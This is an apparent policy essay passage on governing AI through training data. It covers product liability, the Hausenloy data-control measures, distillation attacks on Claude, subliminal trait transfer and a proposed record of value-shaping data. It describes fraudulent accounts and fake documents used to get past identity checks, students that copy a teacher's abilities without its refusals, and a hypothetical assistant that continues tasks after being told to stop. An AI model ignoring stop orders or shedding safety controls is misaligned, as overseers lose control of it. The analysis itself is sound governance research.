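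A new EU directive on product liability should make her claim easier to prove. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. She does not have to prove carelessness or trace the defect to particular data. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The hospital may count as a manufacturer if its fine-tuning substantially modified the model, and the developer may be liable if its own component was defective.

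Provenance would then matter mainly to the companies when dividing the cost of compensation among themselves. Good records could show whether the fault came from the hospital's letters, the pretraining mix or a dataset the developer had bought. A vendor might argue that its dataset is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, so a claim against the vendor would probably have to rest on the contract.

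The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A job applicant rejected by biased software would have to use discrimination law, normally against the employer. A company can also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In early 2025, a developer could have used this defence for emergent misalignment with some justification, but it would be much harder to use now because the effect has appeared in many published experiments.

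American law is less settled. A mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her product-liability claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on what makes a chatbot defective.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to a data remedy for people harmed by a system. Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, relying on a database full of blurry and badly lit pictures. The system repeatedly matched innocent customers, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The FTC held Rite Aid responsible, as the deployer, for failing to check the pictures or test the system. It banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years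 and ordered it to delete the pictures and any models built from them. The order did not provide compensation for the customers.

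## Could control over data help to govern the most capable models?

Courts and regulators usually impose damages, fines and deletion orders after a company has built a model, and often after the model has harmed someone. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that governments act earlier, by using control over training data to govern frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time.

They see three uses for control over training data. Keeping hazardous material out of the data could stop a model from learning to help with a biological weapon. Limiting access to data could slow a developer down, because a larger model needs more text as well as more computing power. They cite estimates that developers will run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032. Choosing the data could also improve a model's behaviour. They suggest, for example, giving more weight to good stories about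 AI, which Anthropic's researchers later tried with some success.

### Five measures

The plan has five main measures in three phases. Canary tokens come first, then reporting and identity checks, and finally mandatory filtering and security if governments still need them.

Canary tokens rely on the publishers of hazardous material to mark it. A virology institute, for example, would hide a random code in a sensitive paper and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately share the code with developers, who would have to search their data and remove every document containing it. This would catch copies on other websites if they kept the code, but not paraphrases or unmarked older papers. If the register leaked, it would serve as an index of dangerous documents. Benchmark authors already use canary strings in a similar way, but filtering them out is voluntary for developers,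 and neither the AI Act nor California's AB 2013 provides for a register.

The reporting rule would require developers and data vendors above a certain threshold to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to an outside body and describe the sources, filters and major changes. An inspector could then find pirated books, collections of hazardous papers or training examples copied from a safety test. Hausenloy and colleagues call this body a third-party evaluator in one place and a government auditor in another. The difference matters because a company might trust only one of them with its data. The nearest equivalent is the EU's confidential technical file, which describes the data but does not include them.

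The identity checks copy a rule that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Vendors would verify who was buying large or sensitive datasets, keep records and report certain buyers to the government. This could expose a group quietly buying material for a dangerous model, but not one that downloaded it for free. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted sales of bulk sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia and several other countries, so vendors of such data already have to know their customers. The rule covers records such as genomes and health data, but not most training text.

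Under mandatory filtering, developers would use classifiers to remove dangerous material, following criteria from government safety agencies, and auditors would check the results. The experiments on filtering suggest that this would be more likely to delay a skilled attacker than to stop one. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the AI Act as a precedent, but its quality rules apply to high-risk systems, not to the pretraining of general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists filtering only as one example of a safety measure. China's standard goes further by setting limits on prohibited content, and many of those limits are political.

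The last measure is to protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as developers protect a model's parameters. Encryption and access controls would make it harder for a rival to steal post-training data or for an intruder to insert 250 poisoned documents. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risks and their physical infrastructure, but this requirement does not mention datasets. Developers already have commercial reasons to protect their data, so this measure would probably meet the least resistance.

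### Data and computing power

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that controlling data is an awkward way to govern AI. One developer's use of a text doesn't stop others from using it, and it is hard to restrict access to anything online. Copies cost almost nothing, and data is easy to hide. At about four bytes per token, the 20.7-trillion-token corpus behind JoyAI-LLM Flash would take up roughly 80 terabytes, which fits on four large hard disks.

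Computing power is easier to control than data because it depends on physical chips that a few companies make and that run in large data centres. Governments can count the chips and block their export, but customs officers could not enforce a similar ban on text. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

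But a count of chips does not show what a developer did with them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations. For the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, training on the half-billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 0.5 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks once its training has used more than 10²⁵, about 500,000 times as many. Someone who monitored only computing power would never notice the documents, although they changed the models' behaviour greatly. Hausenloy and colleagues add that nobody can yet reliably monitor what chips are doing once a data centre is running, and that regulators must keep lowering any threshold as training becomes more efficient.

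*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a focus on data will last longer, because it does not assume that the models with the most computing power are the most dangerous. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also calls for rules on what data developers may collect and use, since a fairly small model can match a larger one if its data is specific enough. It accepts that data is hard to police, but points out that training on it at scale needs computing power, which regulators can detect.

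Control over data works best when combined with control over computing power. A regulator can identify who is training a large model from the chips and electricity they use, and can then demand to see the data. This approach fails for small models trained on specialised data, because they need too little computing power to attract attention.

### Training on another model's output

Synthetic data weakens the case for governing models by controlling data, because a developer can generate it in private without a publisher, crawler or vendor. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged this, but wrote in 2024 that synthetic data was not yet a viable replacement for human text. Developers have since come to rely on synthetic data for much of post-training, and nearly all the experiments on teaching models values used it.

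The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distil a company's model without permission, and so benefit from the computing power used to train it without owning the chips. Distillation can therefore undermine export controls.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it was accusing seven, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, that would be 151 billion tokens, less than 1% of the JoyAI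 corpus but a very large amount for post-training. Alibaba did not immediately comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supports the accusations, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much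 distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique and says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that writers and artists are suing the American developers for training on their work without permission, which also makes the developers' position awkward.

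The safety concern does not depend on who is right about ownership. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that a student can copy a teacher's abilities without copying the controls around them. Distillation aims to make the average difference between the student's answers S(x) and the teacher's answers T(x) smaller than some small number ε:

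average of d(S(x), T(x)) ≤ ε

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and that d is 1 when the two models disagree about whether to help and 0 otherwise. If the teacher refused all the weapons requests and the student answered them all, but the two agreed on everything else, the average difference would be only 0.0001, and the student would count as an almost perfect copy by this measure.

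Filtering dangerous subjects out of the student's data might not help. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the student learns to reason better in general. The company has an interest in restricting distillation and gives no figures for this claim, so outside researchers should test it.

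Identity checks have had limited success. Anthropic asks some suspicious users to prove who they are, but *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies fake documents and recruits people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. Resellers can offer Claude at 70–90% below the official price partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such records from data vendors. A rule for vendors would target these sales, but the vendors have little reason to obey it.

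A technical test might at least show afterwards that a developer had copied a model. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measured whether a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning more like the first group or the second. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the test identified every distilled suspect. The models were small, however, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and suspects of 3 billion. A real suspect might also predict Claude's style well because its training data included text by Claude from the web, so the comparison models would need similar training data.

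The legal response in the US is still modest. The bill that Johnson describes would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass a tougher bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation by mid-October. The security agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could mislead customers who were wrongly suspected.

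The EU's public summary is more even-handed, because developers must already name in it the models on the market that generated their synthetic data. A company that had secretly copied Claude would have to admit it or publish a false summary, and so would an American company that had distilled a Chinese model.

Knowing which model was the teacher also matters when a company distils its own models. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues) reports that hidden traits pass only between models built on the same base model, so a company that trains new models on the output of related older ones is more exposed than a foreign competitor. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students picked up a teacher's fondness for dolphins from its paraphrases of other texts, even when the texts contradicted it. The effect was 18 percentage points with contradictory texts and 19 with unrelated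 ones. The paper concludes that filtering is probably insufficient, but that tracking where data came from and testing the teacher may still work. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the prompts used to generate the data also affect which traits pass to the student.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy questioned these findings, telling Scientific American that she suspected the researchers had left some references to the traits in the training data. Cloud replied that even the teacher model did no better than chance at matching the numbers to the traits.

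### A proposed record of value-shaping data

The EU's confidential file must explain a developer's main design choices, but no rule specifically requires an entry for each attempt to change a model's values. One could look like this. It is a proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. Whenever a developer added or removed material to change how a model tends to behave, it would record:

1. what the material was, how much there was and when it entered or left training, and for synthetic data, which model generated it and with what prompts
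2. the reason for the change and who asked for it, including any customer or government
3. the results of tests before and after, and how closely those tests resemble the material
4. the name of the person who approved the change and had the power to refuse it.

Suppose a developer finds that its assistant sometimes continues a task after a user tells it to stop. The training team generates 200,000 documents in which AI systems stop when told to, and plans to add them during midtraining. It first trains two versions of a smaller model, one with the documents and one without, and gives each version three tests of 500 scenarios.

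| Behaviour tested | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores an order to stop, in scenarios like those in the documents | 24% | 3% |
| Ignores an order to stop, in scenarios by a team that had not seen the documents | 18% | 14% |
| Carries out a plainly unlawful order | 2% | 6% |

The second and third rows both show a change of four points, but they are not equally convincing. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

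√(p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500)

which is 2.3 points for the second row and 1.2 for the third. The improvement in unfamiliar situations is therefore 1.7 standard errors and could be chance. The increase in unlawful obedience is more than three, so it is probably real, although a second pair of training runs would be a better check.

The developer could truthfully announce that it had cut the problem from 24% to 3%. The head of training, who has to sign the record, would see that the documents may mainly have made the model more obedient. She could refuse to sign until the team added examples of AI systems that stop when told to but refuse unlawful orders, and reran the tests. The record would keep both sets of results.

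The signature would mean little unless someone outside the training team could question it. A board committee or embedded evaluators could review the entries. In the EU, the AI Office could demand the entries under its existing powers and fine a developer that supplied misleading information.

The record would miss changes that nobody intended. A team that added insecure code to improve a model's programming, or adopted a new quality filter, would not think it was shaping the model's values. Developers would need to run the same behavioural tests after any large change to the data, whatever its purpose.

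### Objections

Cost is a problem for small developers. The paperwork is cheap, but comparing models with and without the material requires extra training runs, and those in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 each. A large company could easily afford this, but a university team might have to give up the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would limit reporting to developers who spend more than a certain amount on training. This would also exempt small models with specialised data, where rules on data have the greatest advantage over rules on computing power. A compromise would be to require only the written parts from small developers, plus tests if their models handle hazardous subjects. Developers who already publish their data would have little to add.

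Detailed records could also help attackers. They could learn what to look for from a list of removed documents, or adapt a successful recipe for instilling good values to instil bad ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes a register of important decisions about frontier AI, suggests keeping sensitive content secret but disclosing that a record exists. The public would then know, for example, that a developer had changed how its model responds to shutdown orders and who had approved the change, but only inspectors would see the documents. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that companies submit their reports through a secure government platform. If the reports included the datasets, a single break-in could expose every developer's data, so it seems safer for inspectors to examine the datasets on each developer's premises.

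A more serious worry is that governments would use these powers to control what models say. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what is harmful and that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. They propose making such decisions transparent instead of prescribing universal definitions. That works for reporting, but mandatory filtering requires somebody to define what developers must remove, and Hausenloy and colleagues give that job to government agencies. A record of reasons is less dangerous because it forbids nothing. Officials who dislike what they read could still apply quiet pressure, so the entries should name any government that asked for a change.

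Tests of the finished model have a big advantage over data controls, since they can reveal harmful behaviour whatever caused it. Some developers may argue that tests make data controls unnecessary, but tests can miss a backdoor. A regulator who could use only one of the two should probably choose tests, and then ask what data the developer had added to pass them.
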